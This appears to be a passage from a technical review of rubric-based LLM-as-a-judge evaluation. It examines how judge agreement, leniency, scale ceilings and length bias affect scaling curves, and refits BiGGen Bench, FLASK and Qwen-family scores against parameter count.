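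GPT-4 therefore drafted half of the BiGGen Bench questions, and two other versions of GPT-4 were among the five judges. Work on medical questions shows why the human checks matter. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) scored the same physician-written answers with rubrics from different sources. Physicians' own rubrics gave an average score of 0.366. Rubrics that Qwen3-14B wrote without examples gave −0.035, because the penalties outweighed the points earned. When the prompt included physicians' rubrics for similar questions, the average was 0.408, and the correlation with scores from the physicians' own rubrics rose from 0.33 to 0.48. BiGGen Bench used the safer method, with handwritten examples from the same task and a human review afterwards.

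### How closely judges match people

To check their judges, Kim and colleagues collected 3,236 human ratings of answers from a few of the 103 models. They measured agreement with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the judge's scores rise in exact proportion to the human ratings and 0 if the two have no linear relation.

| Capability | GPT-4-Turbo | Majority vote of five judges |
|---|---|---|
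| Grounding (keeping to the information given) | 0.718 | 0.715 |
| Reasoning | 0.695 | 0.674 |
| Safety | 0.692 | 0.687 |
| Planning | 0.678 | 0.708 |
| Instruction following | 0.647 | 0.646 |
| Refinement (improving a draft) | 0.578 | 0.575 |
| Multilingual | 0.574 | 0.611 |
| Tool use | 0.551 | 0.529 |
| Theory of mind (inferring what others think) | 0.478 | 0.497 |
| Average | 0.623 | 0.627 |

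At a correlation of 0.623, the judge's marks account for about 39% of the variation in people's marks. That is enough to be useful, but a single mark is a poor guide to what a person would give. The vote improved on GPT-4-Turbo in only three of the nine capabilities.

Newer judges have not done much better on these answers. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) re-marked 2,780 of them with GPT-4.1 and obtained a correlation of 0.636, compared with 0.605 for the original GPT-4 marks. People also disagree with one another, and *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) treats their level of agreement as the practical limit on how well a judge can do. It reports correlations between judge and human marks from 0.156 for inventing acronyms to 0.575 for image generation. Concrete yes-or-no items are easier to judge. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*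 (2026), a 20B judge gave the same verdict as people on 89.3% of 664 items about reasoning answers.

Correlation also ignores how harsh a judge is. If a judge took one mark off every answer, its correlation with people would not change.

### Do finer rubrics give more accurate marks?

FLASK and BiGGen Bench report conflicting results on whether a judge's marks correlate better with human marks when it uses skill-specific rubrics instead of a general one. FLASK compared GPT-4's marks with those of ten human labellers on 200 questions answered by four models. The correlation was 0.732 with a rubric for each skill and 0.673 with a single general rubric. BiGGen Bench found the highest correlations with a rubric for each question, but FLASK's skill rubrics did worse there than a general rubric.

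Kim and colleagues suggest that the order of construction explains the difference. Ye and colleagues fixed their 12 skills first and then matched them to questions where they naturally applied. Kim and colleagues wrote each BiGGen Bench question to test a particular capability and then wrote a rubric for it, so a ready-made skill rubric may not measure what the question was meant to test.

How such studies test rubrics may also affect their results. FLASK's human labellers marked each skill separately, using the skill rubrics. The general rubric gave only one mark per answer, which Ye and colleagues copied to every skill before calculating the correlation. That mark could not reflect any difference between, say, an answer's readability and its logic, so the comparison favoured skill rubrics. In both studies, the best rubric was the kind the benchmark was designed around.

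In a more recent comparison, Dhole found that judges were best at telling a physician's answer from a bad one when they used criteria written for each question. The comparison used HealthBench questions and Qwen judges of several sizes, and also tested no rubric, five general criteria, and 37 criteria shared among many questions. With coarser rubrics, both answers often met the criteria and tied. Such ties would make a better model look no better than a worse one on a scaling curve. But Dhole produced the bad answers by having a model follow the rubrics of unrelated questions. These answers are especially likely to fail question-specific criteria, and real weak answers may be harder to detect.

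Adding levels to a criterion can also make marking less reliable. When *ResearchRubrics* (2025) replaced three-level marks with yes-or-no marks, agreement between judges and people rose by about 20 points, to between 0.72 and 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Part of that rise comes from having fewer options, since random guessing among equally common labels would score about 0.33 with three levels and 0.50 with two. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the closest match with people on a 0–5 scale and the weakest on a 0–10 scale. Graded marks can smooth a scaling curve, so a researcher has to weigh that benefit against less reliable marking.

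*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics made judges agree more with one another but did not increase their agreement with people.

The reference answer can matter more than the rubric. When Ye and colleagues removed the skill rubrics from GPT-4's instructions, the correlation between its scores and people's scores fell from 0.732 to 0.696. Removing the written rationale lowered it to 0.683, and removing the reference answer lowered it to 0.566. Li and colleagues also got their best results with a reference answer labelled with a score of 5. When they labelled the reference with a lower score, several judges tended to give other answers that same score.

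### Small judges are less dependable

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked Qwen3 models whether answers met single yes-or-no criteria. The models' written verdicts were 37% accurate at 0.6B parameters, 52% at 1.7B, 79% at 4B and 89% at 8B. The smallest model did worse than chance, perhaps partly because some of its outputs contained no readable verdict.

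The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the same models' internal activations, and it reached 80% at 0.6B parameters and 91% at 8B. A small model therefore contains much of the information a judge needs, even though it cannot yet output it reliably. The reference labels came from GPT-4o, though people who checked 600 decisions agreed with about 91% of them.

Small judges are also more sensitive to presentation. When Li and colleagues listed the five levels of each BiGGen Bench rubric from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5, GPT-4o changed 24% of its marks and Qwen3-8B changed 46%. GPT-4o's correlation with people barely changed, from 0.615 to 0.623, so the correlation can stay steady even when many marks change.

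Judges that compare two answers can also favour one because of its position. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured this effect at 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19 points for Qwen3 8B. FLASK and BiGGen Bench avoid this problem by marking one answer at a time.

### What judge errors do to a scaling curve

A small model of the judge shows which errors matter. Let x be log₁₀ of the parameter count, and suppose the true quality of answers rises along the line q = α + βx. The judge's average mark for a model is then

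m = a + cq + gx + e

Here a is the judge's general leniency or harshness, and c is the share of a true difference in quality that survives in the marks. The term g is the number of marks that each tenfold increase in size adds for reasons unrelated to quality, and e is random error. Substituting for q gives

m = (a + cα) + (cβ + g)x + e

A fitted line therefore has slope cβ + g instead of β. If quality rises by 0.6 marks per tenfold increase in parameter count, with c = 0.7 and g = 0.1, the measured slope is 0.52, which is close to the true value only because the two errors partly cancel.

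A judge's harshness moves the whole scaling line up or down without changing its slope, provided the same judge marks every model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 11 judges on school essays. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, their average marks ranged from 30 points above the human marks to 189 below. On another set of essays, trained human raters differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. Using one judge for small models and another for large models could therefore create or erase a scaling trend.

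#### Random error

According to *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), at least one in five repeated ratings of the same answer differs from the judge's most common rating. Such errors scatter the points around the fitted line and lower R², but on average they do not change the line's slope.

Random marking errors also average out as the number of questions grows. If the error on one answer has a standard deviation of 1 mark, the error in the average of n answers is about 1/√n marks. That is 0.32 marks for a BiGGen Bench task with ten questions, 0.11 for a capability with 85, and 0.04 for an average over 700. Random errors could therefore make a single task's curve look jagged, but they are unlikely to explain much scatter in the overall averages.

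More questions do not help with the other terms, because extra judgements only narrow the uncertainty around a biased estimate (*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

#### Reluctance to use extreme marks

Some judges avoid the ends of the scale, which makes c less than 1 and flattens the slope. The judges in *LLM Judges as Raters* averaged 62 points above the human marks on the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below them on the strongest fifth. Chance exaggerates this pattern, because an essay is more likely to land in the bottom fifth if its human rater was unusually harsh, and even an unbiased judge would tend to mark such an essay higher.

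Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, similarly found that judges rarely gave marks at the top of the scale. They tested three inexpensive language models and two versions of Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted mark. On a set of learners' essays, 36.3% of the human labels were 4 or 5, but none of these judges gave those marks more than 4.2% of the time. Nearly half the labels were averages that fell halfway between two marks and were rounded up, which explains some of the gap. One version of another classifier, Perplexity's Decider, matched the labels almost as often as the human raters did, so the problem is not universal.

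Human marks are also an imperfect standard for checking the judge. Ye and colleagues found that their human labellers favoured the middle of the scale, so a judge that closely matched them could still understate the difference between small and large models.

Adding judges may not correct the problem. Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets of graded criteria. When Jev was confidently wrong, the three language models repeated its mistake 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. Pooling the judges' marks never clearly improved on the best single judge.

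#### A ceiling

Other judges are too generous. On the BiGGen Bench answers, DeepSeek-V3 gave the top mark more than half the time. Once a model gets mostly fives, a better one can score only slightly higher. Suppose a 10B model averages 4.2 out of 5, and each tenfold increase in parameters would add 0.6 marks if the scale had no top. A 100B model might average 4.8, but a 1,000B model could not average 5.4. The curve would bend even earlier, because individual answers reach 5 before the average does. Anyone who saw only the scores might conclude that larger models had stopped improving.

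Marks can also become less reliable when the systems being graded are stronger. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two judges' verdicts on three research assistants. The judges' agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa (1 is perfect), was 0.654 for the weakest assistant and 0.398 for the strongest.

Stricter rubrics leave more room. On FLASK's 89 hardest questions, scores were lower overall with the question-specific checklists than with the skill rubrics.

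#### A bias that grows with model size

The term g is the most dangerous because it can create a trend in scores where quality is flat. It appears when larger models give answers with features that raise the judge's scores, such as greater length or fluency. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying the same correction to two models' scores can reverse their order if the judge's errors differ between the models.

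A judge may also give higher scores to its own style. *CyclicJudge* (2026) describes a Qwen model that tied for first place under its own judgement but came last by consensus. This bias raises the scores of one model family. It changes the slope of a scaling curve pooled across families if that family's models are mostly large or mostly small, and otherwise adds scatter.

Longer answers are the best-studied case. Ye and colleagues had GPT-3.5 make its own answers wordier without changing their content, then checked how often GPT-4 gave them the same mark as before. The marks were least stable with a general rubric, more stable with skill rubrics and most stable with question-specific checklists. This is good evidence for specific rubrics, because the test varied length but not content.

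Kim and colleagues used a weaker test, comparing length and mark across 78,795 judgements by GPT-4-Turbo. They reported a correlation of 0.05 and an R² of 0.049. These cannot both be right, because R² in a regression with one predictor is the square of the correlation, which here would be 0.0025. The figure given as R² is probably the correlation itself, since the reported p-value, 2.69 × 10⁻⁴², fits a correlation of about 0.049 in a sample of this size.

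Whether R² is 0.0024 or 0.049 affects how much answer length could matter. In the published regression line, answers grow by 12.5 tokens for each extra mark. Dividing R² by that slope gives the expected change in marks per extra token. With an R² of 0.0024, 100 extra tokens are associated with about 0.02 extra marks, which would hardly affect a scaling curve. With an R² of 0.049, they are associated with 0.39 extra marks. In that case, if models ten times larger wrote answers 100 tokens longer, the added length could account for much of an apparent scaling trend.

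Even the smaller figure does not rule out a length bias. Weak models may ramble, and if the judge rewarded length but penalized poor content, the two effects could cancel and leave a correlation near zero. Some questions also need longer answers than others, regardless of the answers' quality. Kim and colleagues did no further length tests because of the cost.

### Checks to make before trusting a rubric score

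- Have people mark answers from models of many sizes, and plot the judge's mark minus the human mark against log₁₀N. A sloping line means that the judge distorts the scaling trend. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1 mark and the models are spread evenly from 1B to 100B parameters, about 1,200 independent answers would measure this slope to within roughly 0.1 marks per tenfold increase. BiGGen Bench has more than enough human ratings, but they cover only four models (six for multilingual tasks), too few to separate the effect of size from other differences.
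- Have at least two people mark some of the same answers, to learn how much agreement is possible.
- Test the rubric on answers whose marks are already known. The reference answer should earn a 5. For the lower marks, Li and colleagues had one model write an answer to fit each description and another model check the fit.
- Plot the share of each mark from 1 to 5 against model size. If large models earn mostly fives, add harder questions before concluding that progress has slowed.
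- Lengthen some answers without adding content, for small and large models alike, and see whether their marks rise.
- Mark a sample again with the rubric levels in reverse order, and then with a judge from another developer. Refit the scaling curve each time to see how far its slope moves. Agreement between the judges is reassuring only if human marks support it, since judges share many errors.
- Use one dated version of the judge for every model, and mark the old answers again if it changes.

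## Fitting scores against parameter count: what the rubric studies found

Once a judge model has marked every answer, each model has an average mark for each capability. Researchers then plot these marks against parameter count and usually fit a straight line:

score = a + b·log₁₀(N)

With N in billions, a is the fitted score of a 1B model, because log₁₀(1) is 0, and b is again the gain per tenfold increase in size. Least squares picks the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line.

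Kim and colleagues report a line of this kind for each BiGGen Bench capability. They do not state the base of their logarithm, but it can be inferred by refitting the base models' published reasoning scores. A fit against log₁₀ of N in billions gives a slope of 0.74, an intercept of 1.71 and an R² of 0.51, all matching the reported values. Natural logarithms would give a slope of 0.32.

### The BiGGen Bench regressions

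The fitted line for the average score of base models is 1.98 + 0.68·log₁₀(N), where N is the parameter count in billions. It gives 1.98 at 1B, 2.66 at 10B and 3.34 at 100B. Doubling the parameter count adds about 0.2 marks, and gaining a full mark takes a model about 30 times larger. The line for chat models, 2.87 + 0.44·log₁₀(N), starts higher but rises more slowly, so gaining a full mark takes a model almost 190 times larger.

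| Capability | Slope, base models | R², base models | Slope, chat models | R², chat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool usage | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Planning | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Grounding | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Instruction following | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Theory of mind | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Safety | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
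| Refinement | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Multilingual | not tested | not tested | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Average without multilingual | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

GPT-4-Turbo assigned all the scores. Kim and colleagues report 28 base models and 61 chat models, but their table of scores lists 32 base models, which leaves 57 chat models. Their p-values fit the counts from the table better.

An R² of 0.47 means that the squared errors from predicting each model's score with the fitted line add up to 53% of the squared errors from guessing the overall average for every model. This is good evidence that larger base models tended to score higher in this group, since a correlation this strong would arise by chance about twice in 100,000 tries.

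The fit is a weak basis for predicting any single model's score. For reasoning, where R² is 0.51, base models typically fall about 0.45 marks from the line, which is as much as the line rises when model size quadruples. A 7B model could therefore easily score like a typical 28B model or a typical 2B one.

An R² of 0.47 does not mean that parameter count causes 47% of the improvement, because larger models often differ from smaller ones in training data and training compute too, and the fit counts those effects as effects of size. R² also depends on which models are in the group. Google's Gemma 7B base model averaged 1.34 for reasoning, below the 2B version's 2.16, which is so odd that a fault in the test set-up seems more likely than a weak model. Leaving out that model raises R² from 0.51 to 0.55.

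Each dot in the two scatter plots in the main text is an average over eight capabilities and combines nearly 700 answers, so the plots don't show whether each capability improves smoothly. The evidence for individual capabilities is the fitted lines in the table, but a fitted line is straight no matter how the points lie around it.

#### Comparing the slopes

Kim and colleagues conclude from the steep slopes for reasoning and tool usage that extra parameters do more for a base model than help it store facts. The slopes are fairly uncertain, with a 95% range for reasoning of about 0.5 to 1.0. Comparisons between capabilities are more precise because both slopes are fitted to the same models. The tool usage slope exceeds the refinement slope by about 0.2, with a standard error of 0.07. That standard error is probably too small because it was calculated as if the models were independent, but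 several are built from one another.

A steeper slope may also reflect the questions rather than the capability. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that 70% on one set of reasoning questions does not necessarily show more ability than 50% on another, because the sets can differ in difficulty. That study rates each of 15 models by the difficulty level at which the model succeeds half the time, and also finds clear scaling curves against parameter count. BiGGen Bench has no common scale of difficulty. Its 1B base models start at about 1.3 for tool usage, near the bottom of the scoring scale, and at about 2.1 for refinement, so they have more room to improve in tool usage.

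### One family at a time: Qwen1.5

Comparing models within one family removes many of the differences between developers. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of small models with heavily compressed weights, found a correlation between size and damage to the models' knowledge of rare words. Because the correlation ran across families, weaker families could have produced it, so the study also compared the smallest and largest members of each of six families. In five of them, the larger model had suffered less damage.

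BiGGen Bench includes seven base models from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family, released in early 2024. The table gives their average scores, then the slope and R² of a line fitted to each column.

| Model | Grounding | Instruction following | Planning | Reasoning | Refinement | Safety | Theory of mind | Tool usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 2.03 | 2.12 | 1.70 | 1.58 | 2.16 | 2.01 | 1.80 | 1.28 |
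| 1.8B | 2.54 | 2.85 | 2.39 | 1.98 | 2.61 | 2.48 | 2.55 | 1.53 |
| 4B | 2.89 | 2.94 | 2.73 | 2.45 | 2.70 | 3.33 | 2.73 | 1.90 |
| 7B | 2.99 | 3.14 | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.83 | 3.10 | 2.77 | 2.49 |
| 14B | 3.54 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 3.00 | 3.09 | 2.58 | 3.16 | 2.91 |
| 32B | 3.33 | 3.64 | 3.51 | 3.31 | 3.12 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 2.93 |
| 72B | 3.49 | 3.60 | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.23 | 3.94 | 3.38 | 2.99 |
| Slope | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
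| R² | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Every R² is well above the corresponding value for base models from all families combined, which was 0.51 for reasoning, 0.62 for tool usage and 0.38 for safety.

#### The arithmetic for reasoning

Let x be log₁₀(N) and y the reasoning score. The average x is 0.844 and the average y is 2.603. For each model, take the difference between its x and the average x, and likewise for y. Multiplying the two differences and adding up the products over the seven models gives 2.818. Squaring the x differences and adding them up gives 3.271. The slope is the first sum divided by the second:

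b = 2.818 / 3.271 = 0.861

The line must pass through the point of averages, so a = 2.603 − 0.861 × 0.844 = 1.876.

| Model | x | Score | Fitted line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | −0.30 | 1.58 | 1.62 | −0.04 |
| 1.8B | 0.26 | 1.98 | 2.10 | −0.12 |
| 4B | 0.60 | 2.45 | 2.39 | +0.06 |
| 7B | 0.85 | 2.65 | 2.60 | +0.05 |
| 14B | 1.15 | 3.00 | 2.86 | +0.14 |
| 32B | 1.51 | 3.31 | 3.17 | +0.14 |
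| 72B | 1.86 | 3.25 | 3.48 | −0.23 |

The squares of the values in the last column add up to 0.109. The squared differences between the scores and their average add up to 2.536. R² is therefore 1 − 0.109/2.536, or 0.96.

#### How far to trust an R² of 0.96

With seven points spread over a 144-fold range of sizes, a straight-line fit will have a high R² for almost any score that mostly rises. If the three smallest models all had the same low score and the four largest all had the same high one, with a single jump between 4B and 7B, the R² would still be 0.70, the same as for safety in the real data. A high R² therefore cannot rule out a jump, so the changes from one Qwen1.5 model to the next need a separate look.

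When the fit is limited to the four models from 7B to 72B, R² falls to 0.80 for reasoning and 0.69 for tool usage. The slope also falls, from 0.86 to 0.61 for reasoning and from 0.92 to 0.43 for tool usage. The differences in the reasoning table show the same flattening. They are negative at both ends of the range and positive in the middle, so the points form an arch instead of scattering randomly around the line.

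Averaging the scores for the eight capabilities gives an R² of 0.97, higher than for any single capability. The drop in the safety score at 14B parameters, for example, almost disappears in the average.

R² is much higher for Qwen1.5 than for all families together because the Qwen1.5 scores are less scattered. Their typical distance from the reasoning line is 0.15 marks, a third of the distance across families. The full set of base models covers a similarly wide range, so range does not explain the difference.

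Two other model families in the published scores, Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama, follow the same pattern. Code Llama is Llama 2 with further training on computer code.

| Reasoning score | 7B | 13B or 14B | 32B or 34B | 70B or 72B | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 (seven sizes) | 2.65 | 3.00 | 3.31 | 3.25 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Llama 2 (three sizes) | 2.18 | 2.28 | not tested | 3.06 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
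| Code Llama (four sizes) | 1.72 | 2.01 | 2.17 | 2.44 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

R² is even less informative with three or four points, but the heights of the lines matter more here. Scores rise steadily with size within each family, yet the 7B Qwen1.5 model outscores the 70B Code Llama. A single line fitted to all three families runs between them and misses most of their models. Much of the variation across families that size doesn't explain comes from differences in their starting scores.

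### Why models of the same size score differently

Training data can matter more than a large difference in size. Microsoft trained phi-1 on code and added a large amount of synthetic textbook-style prose for phi-1.5. Both models have 1.3B parameters and the same architecture. On BiGGen Bench, phi-1 averages 1.00 for reasoning, the lowest possible score, and phi-1.5 averages 2.24. On the line fitted to all base models, that gap corresponds to almost a 50-fold difference in size.

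Kim and colleagues use Code Llama and Llemma, which is Code Llama with further training on mathematical text, to test how particular kinds of training data affect reasoning scores. Code Llama's extra training on code did not raise its scores above Llama 2's, and at 7B the score fell from 2.18 to 1.72. Training on mathematical text then raised the score to 2.24 at 7B, and from 2.17 to 2.75 at 34B. Kim and colleagues suspect that the natural language in the mathematical data, which included scientific papers, made the difference.

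Differences in training compute also make it hard to attribute score gains to parameter count alone. Training a standard model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the parameter count and D is the number of training tokens. If every model in a family trains on the same number of tokens, compute rises in proportion to N, and no fit can separate their effects. If larger models train on more tokens, the slope includes some of the benefit of the extra data. Models of equal size from different families can also differ widely in D. For example, Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion.

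The BiGGen Bench scores do not show a consistent benefit from those extra tokens. Averaged over eight capabilities, the Llama 3 base model scores higher than Llama 2 at the small end (2.74 at 8B against 2.46 at 7B) but lower at 70B (3.12 against 3.32). Among the 70B chat models, Llama 3 scores higher, as expected (4.01 against 3.67). The base models had to infer the form of a good answer from three worked examples, so their scores probably also depend on how well each model handles that prompt.

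Post-training, the further training that produces a chat model, changes scores without adding parameters. OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has public versions from each stage. Its planning score is 1.93 as a base model, 2.96 after training on example answers and 3.27 after training on preferences between answers. Its reasoning scores at the same stages are 1.84, 2.40 and 2.47, so nearly all of the reasoning gain came from training on example answers.

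Post-training can still have a large effect on newer models. *RubricHub* (2026) used rubrics to select training examples and to reward good answers. This training raised the Qwen3 14B base model's score on ArenaHard V2, a test of general chat, from 5.2 to 74.4. Alibaba's own chat version of the model, also 14B, scored 21.0 without extended reasoning.

The effect can also be confined to one capability. Llama 2 7B Chat averages 4.15 for safety, compared with 4.01 for Llama 3 70B Instruct, but scores far lower in every other capability. Kim and colleagues suggest that Meta's post-training for Llama 2 favoured harmlessness over helpfulness. Such choices help explain why size accounts for only 13% of the variation in chat models' safety scores and 11% in instruction following.

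#### Phi-3-mini

The most striking exception is Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft chat model with 3.8B parameters. Its version for shorter texts scored 3.97 for refinement, higher than any other open model in the study, including Llama 3 70B Instruct (3.91) and Qwen1.5 110B Chat (3.88). In reasoning, it scored 3.81, slightly below Llama 3 70B Instruct (3.87) and Qwen1.5 110B Chat (3.94) but above Qwen1.5 72B Chat (3.68).

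The fitted lines for chat models predict scores of about 2.8 for reasoning and 3.0 for refinement for a model of Phi-3-mini's size. Phi-3-mini scored about one point higher on both. An earlier version of GPT-4 also placed it close to the best 70B model on both capabilities, so the result does not depend on a single judge. But its multilingual score was 1.91, near the 1.75 expected for its size and well below Llama 3 70B Instruct's 3.31.

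This uneven profile would make sense if the developers chose training data rich in worked reasoning and mostly in English. Kim and colleagues say the lack of detail about the model's training makes the cause hard to establish, and they propose studying synthetic data in future work.

### The gap between base and chat models

The gap between the fitted lines for base and chat models narrows as size increases, from 0.89 marks at 1B to 0.65 at 10B and 0.41 at 100B. For instruction following, it narrows from 0.98 marks at 1B to 0.32 at 100B.

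These lines are based on different sets of models, so Kim and colleagues also analyzed just the models with both a base and a chat version. They measured scores and sizes in standard deviations. At average size, the chat versions scored 0.44 standard deviations higher, and this advantage shrank by 0.08 for each standard deviation of extra size. It shrank fastest for theory of mind (0.14) and slowest for refinement (0.05). Kim and colleagues write in their introduction that the gaps in reasoning and tool usage do not narrow, but in this analysis they shrank by 0.07 and 0.08, close to the average.

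They favour the explanation that pretraining already gives large base models most of the ability, and a few examples are enough to bring it out. The rubric's maximum score may also contribute, since large chat models already score close to it.

The gap in average score between base and post-trained models narrows with size in some families but not all. For Llama 2, it falls from 0.85 marks at 7B to 0.76 at 13B and 0.35 at 70B. For Qwen1.5, it widens from 0.27 at 0.5B to 0.68 at 7B, then narrows to 0.41 at 72B. The smallest Qwen1.5 models apparently gained little from post-training because they lacked the underlying ability.

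### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts. Many of its layers contain several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The total count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the weights the model uses for one token. In a conventional, or dense, model the two counts are equal.

A model's total and active parameter counts can differ by an order of magnitude. *RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark for judge models, lists both counts for the models whose answers it uses. One of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 30B total parameters and 3B active ones, so its position on the parameter axis changes by a factor of ten depending on which count is used.

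Which parameter count to use depends on the purpose. Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs and roughly limit how much it can store, while active parameters determine most of the computation per token. A mixture-of-experts model usually performs better than a dense model of its active size and worse than a dense model of its total size.

The BiGGen Bench base models include two mixture-of-experts models, both from Mistral. Mixtral 8x7B has about 47B total and 13B active parameters, and Mixtral 8x22B has 141B and 39B. The published reasoning fit matches the one obtained with total parameters. With active parameters, the slope stays at 0.74, but R² falls from 0.51 to 0.45. Since changing the parameter counts of only two out of 32 models causes this drop, a study of recent models, many of which use this design, should report both fits.

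### What other rubric studies found

#### TÜLU in FLASK

FLASK compared four sizes of TÜLU, a 2023 family of chat models built by fine-tuning Meta's original LLaMA models at 7B, 13B, 30B and 65B. It found that larger models did better overall, but that the 12 skills improved at very different rates. Scores for the three logical skills (correctness, robustness and efficiency) rose quickly with model size, while those for readability, harmlessness and metacognition rose slowly.

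Metacognition almost stopped improving after 7B parameters, insightfulness after 13B, and logical efficiency and conciseness after 30B. Ye and colleagues conclude that some skills need large models, while small models can acquire others. They also cite earlier findings that models fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers pick up its style more easily than its accuracy.

Four model sizes over a ninefold range give little evidence of where a skill plateaus. A skill might also seem to stop improving because the judge cannot tell good answers from very good ones, or because the fine-tuning data limits performance regardless of parameter count. Meta trained the two smaller LLaMA models on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion, so some of the gain above 13B may come from extra data.

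Ye and colleagues also split the results by question difficulty. Larger TÜLU models came closer to GPT-3.5 on questions that need only simple everyday knowledge, but fell further behind it on harder ones. A benchmark with more easy questions would have shown a greater benefit from size for these models.

#### GPT-OSS in SCAN

*SCAN* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) splits capabilities much further. It tested 21 models on 3,343 questions in six domains, with tags for narrower subjects such as a programming language or a branch of engineering. For each question, the judge compares answers from three other models and turns what separates the good ones from the bad into weighted criteria. It then scores the tested model's answer from 1 to 3 on each criterion, for a total between 100 and 300.

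The models included both sizes of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's 2025 open-weight family. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest overall score, 242. It ranked first in coding and reasoning and second in mathematics, but seventh in roleplay. GPT-OSS-20B came second in coding but ranked below Qwen3-8B overall, even though Qwen3-8B has well under half as many total parameters.

The 20B model beat the 120B model in two programming languages, C and C#. Some subjects have as few as 19 questions, so a reversal like this could be chance. A safer conclusion is that comparing the same two models can suggest different effects of size in different domains. Wang and colleagues attribute the uneven results in knowledge to uneven coverage in the training data.

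Both GPT-OSS models are mixtures of experts. The smaller has about 21B total parameters and 3.6B active ones, and the larger has about 117B and 5.1B. The larger model is nearly six times the size of the smaller by total parameters, but only 1.4 times by active parameters. Either way, two models are too few to show the shape of a curve.

#### Qwen3 at several sizes

Two 2026 studies tested four sizes of Qwen3, a more recent open model family. Xie and colleagues tested how well the models judge someone else's answer against a rubric. On a set of science questions, the quality of the written verdicts, scored from 0 to 1, rose from 0.41 at 0.6B parameters to 0.44 at 1.7B, 0.50 at 4B and 0.61 at 8B.

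Fine-tuning the models for the task changed how their performance varied with size. On the study's other set of questions, the original models' written verdicts had improved with every increase in size. After fine-tuning, accuracy was 56% at 0.6B, 90% at 1.7B, 81% at 4B and 85% at 8B. The 1.7B model was the most accurate, and a line fitted to the scores of the 1.7B, 4B and 8B models would slope downwards.

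*CroissantMiner* (2026) used four Qwen3 models to extract structured documentation about datasets from research papers. It is related to the rubric studies but is not one of them, because it scores extracted information from 0 to 1 instead of marking open-ended answers from 1 to 5. The researchers ran all the models under the same protocol and scored them on the same items from 66 papers.

| Model | Overall score | Basic fields | Long-form fields |
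|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.376 | 0.586 | 0.272 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.431 | 0.577 | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.482 | 0.659 | 0.393 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.528 | 0.615 | 0.484 |

The overall score is almost perfectly log-linear in model size (R² = 0.99), gaining 0.17 per tenfold increase. Nearly all of the gain comes from the long-form fields. For the basic fields, R² is only 0.28, and the 14B model scores higher than the 32B one. The Qwen1.5 average also follows a straight line even though its components behave quite differently.

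The newer results support the general pattern that scores rise steadily with parameter count within a model family, but the exact BiGGen Bench and FLASK figures are for models from 2023 and 2024. Small models have improved so much since then that the old intercepts would badly underestimate their current scores. No study has repeated the BiGGen Bench regressions on a comparable set of recent models, so it is unknown whether the old slopes still hold.

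### The missing pass-or-fail comparison

A smooth rise in rubric scores does not show that the rubric made it smooth. Showing this requires scoring the same answers both on a graded scale and as pass or fail, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with arithmetic. The main text of the BiGGen Bench paper contains no such comparison. Kim and colleagues correctly say that their results agree with earlier work on continuous measures. But a mixture of easy and hard questions could explain the smooth rise equally well, in which case pass-or-fail scores would also have risen smoothly.

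The published averages don't show whether the share of tool usage answers scoring 5 stayed at zero across the Qwen1.5 family, climbed steadily with size or jumped at one size. The 0.5B model averages 1.275, so at most 6.9% of its answers can have earned a 5, and that maximum would require every other answer to earn a 1. The 72B model averages 2.987, which is compatible with any share of fives from zero to almost 50%.

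*The LALA Benchmark* (2026) comes closest to the missing comparison. It tests literary and linguistic analysis with 236 questions, and human markers gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points. Across 17 models, parameter count correlated at 0.56 with the mean score and at 0.70 with the number of answers that earned full credit, so the stricter measure followed size at least as closely as the graded one. However, the sizes of the three proprietary models are estimates, and among the 14 models with disclosed sizes, no measure had a statistically significant relation with parameter count. Correlations also provide little evidence about whether scores rise gradually or suddenly with size.

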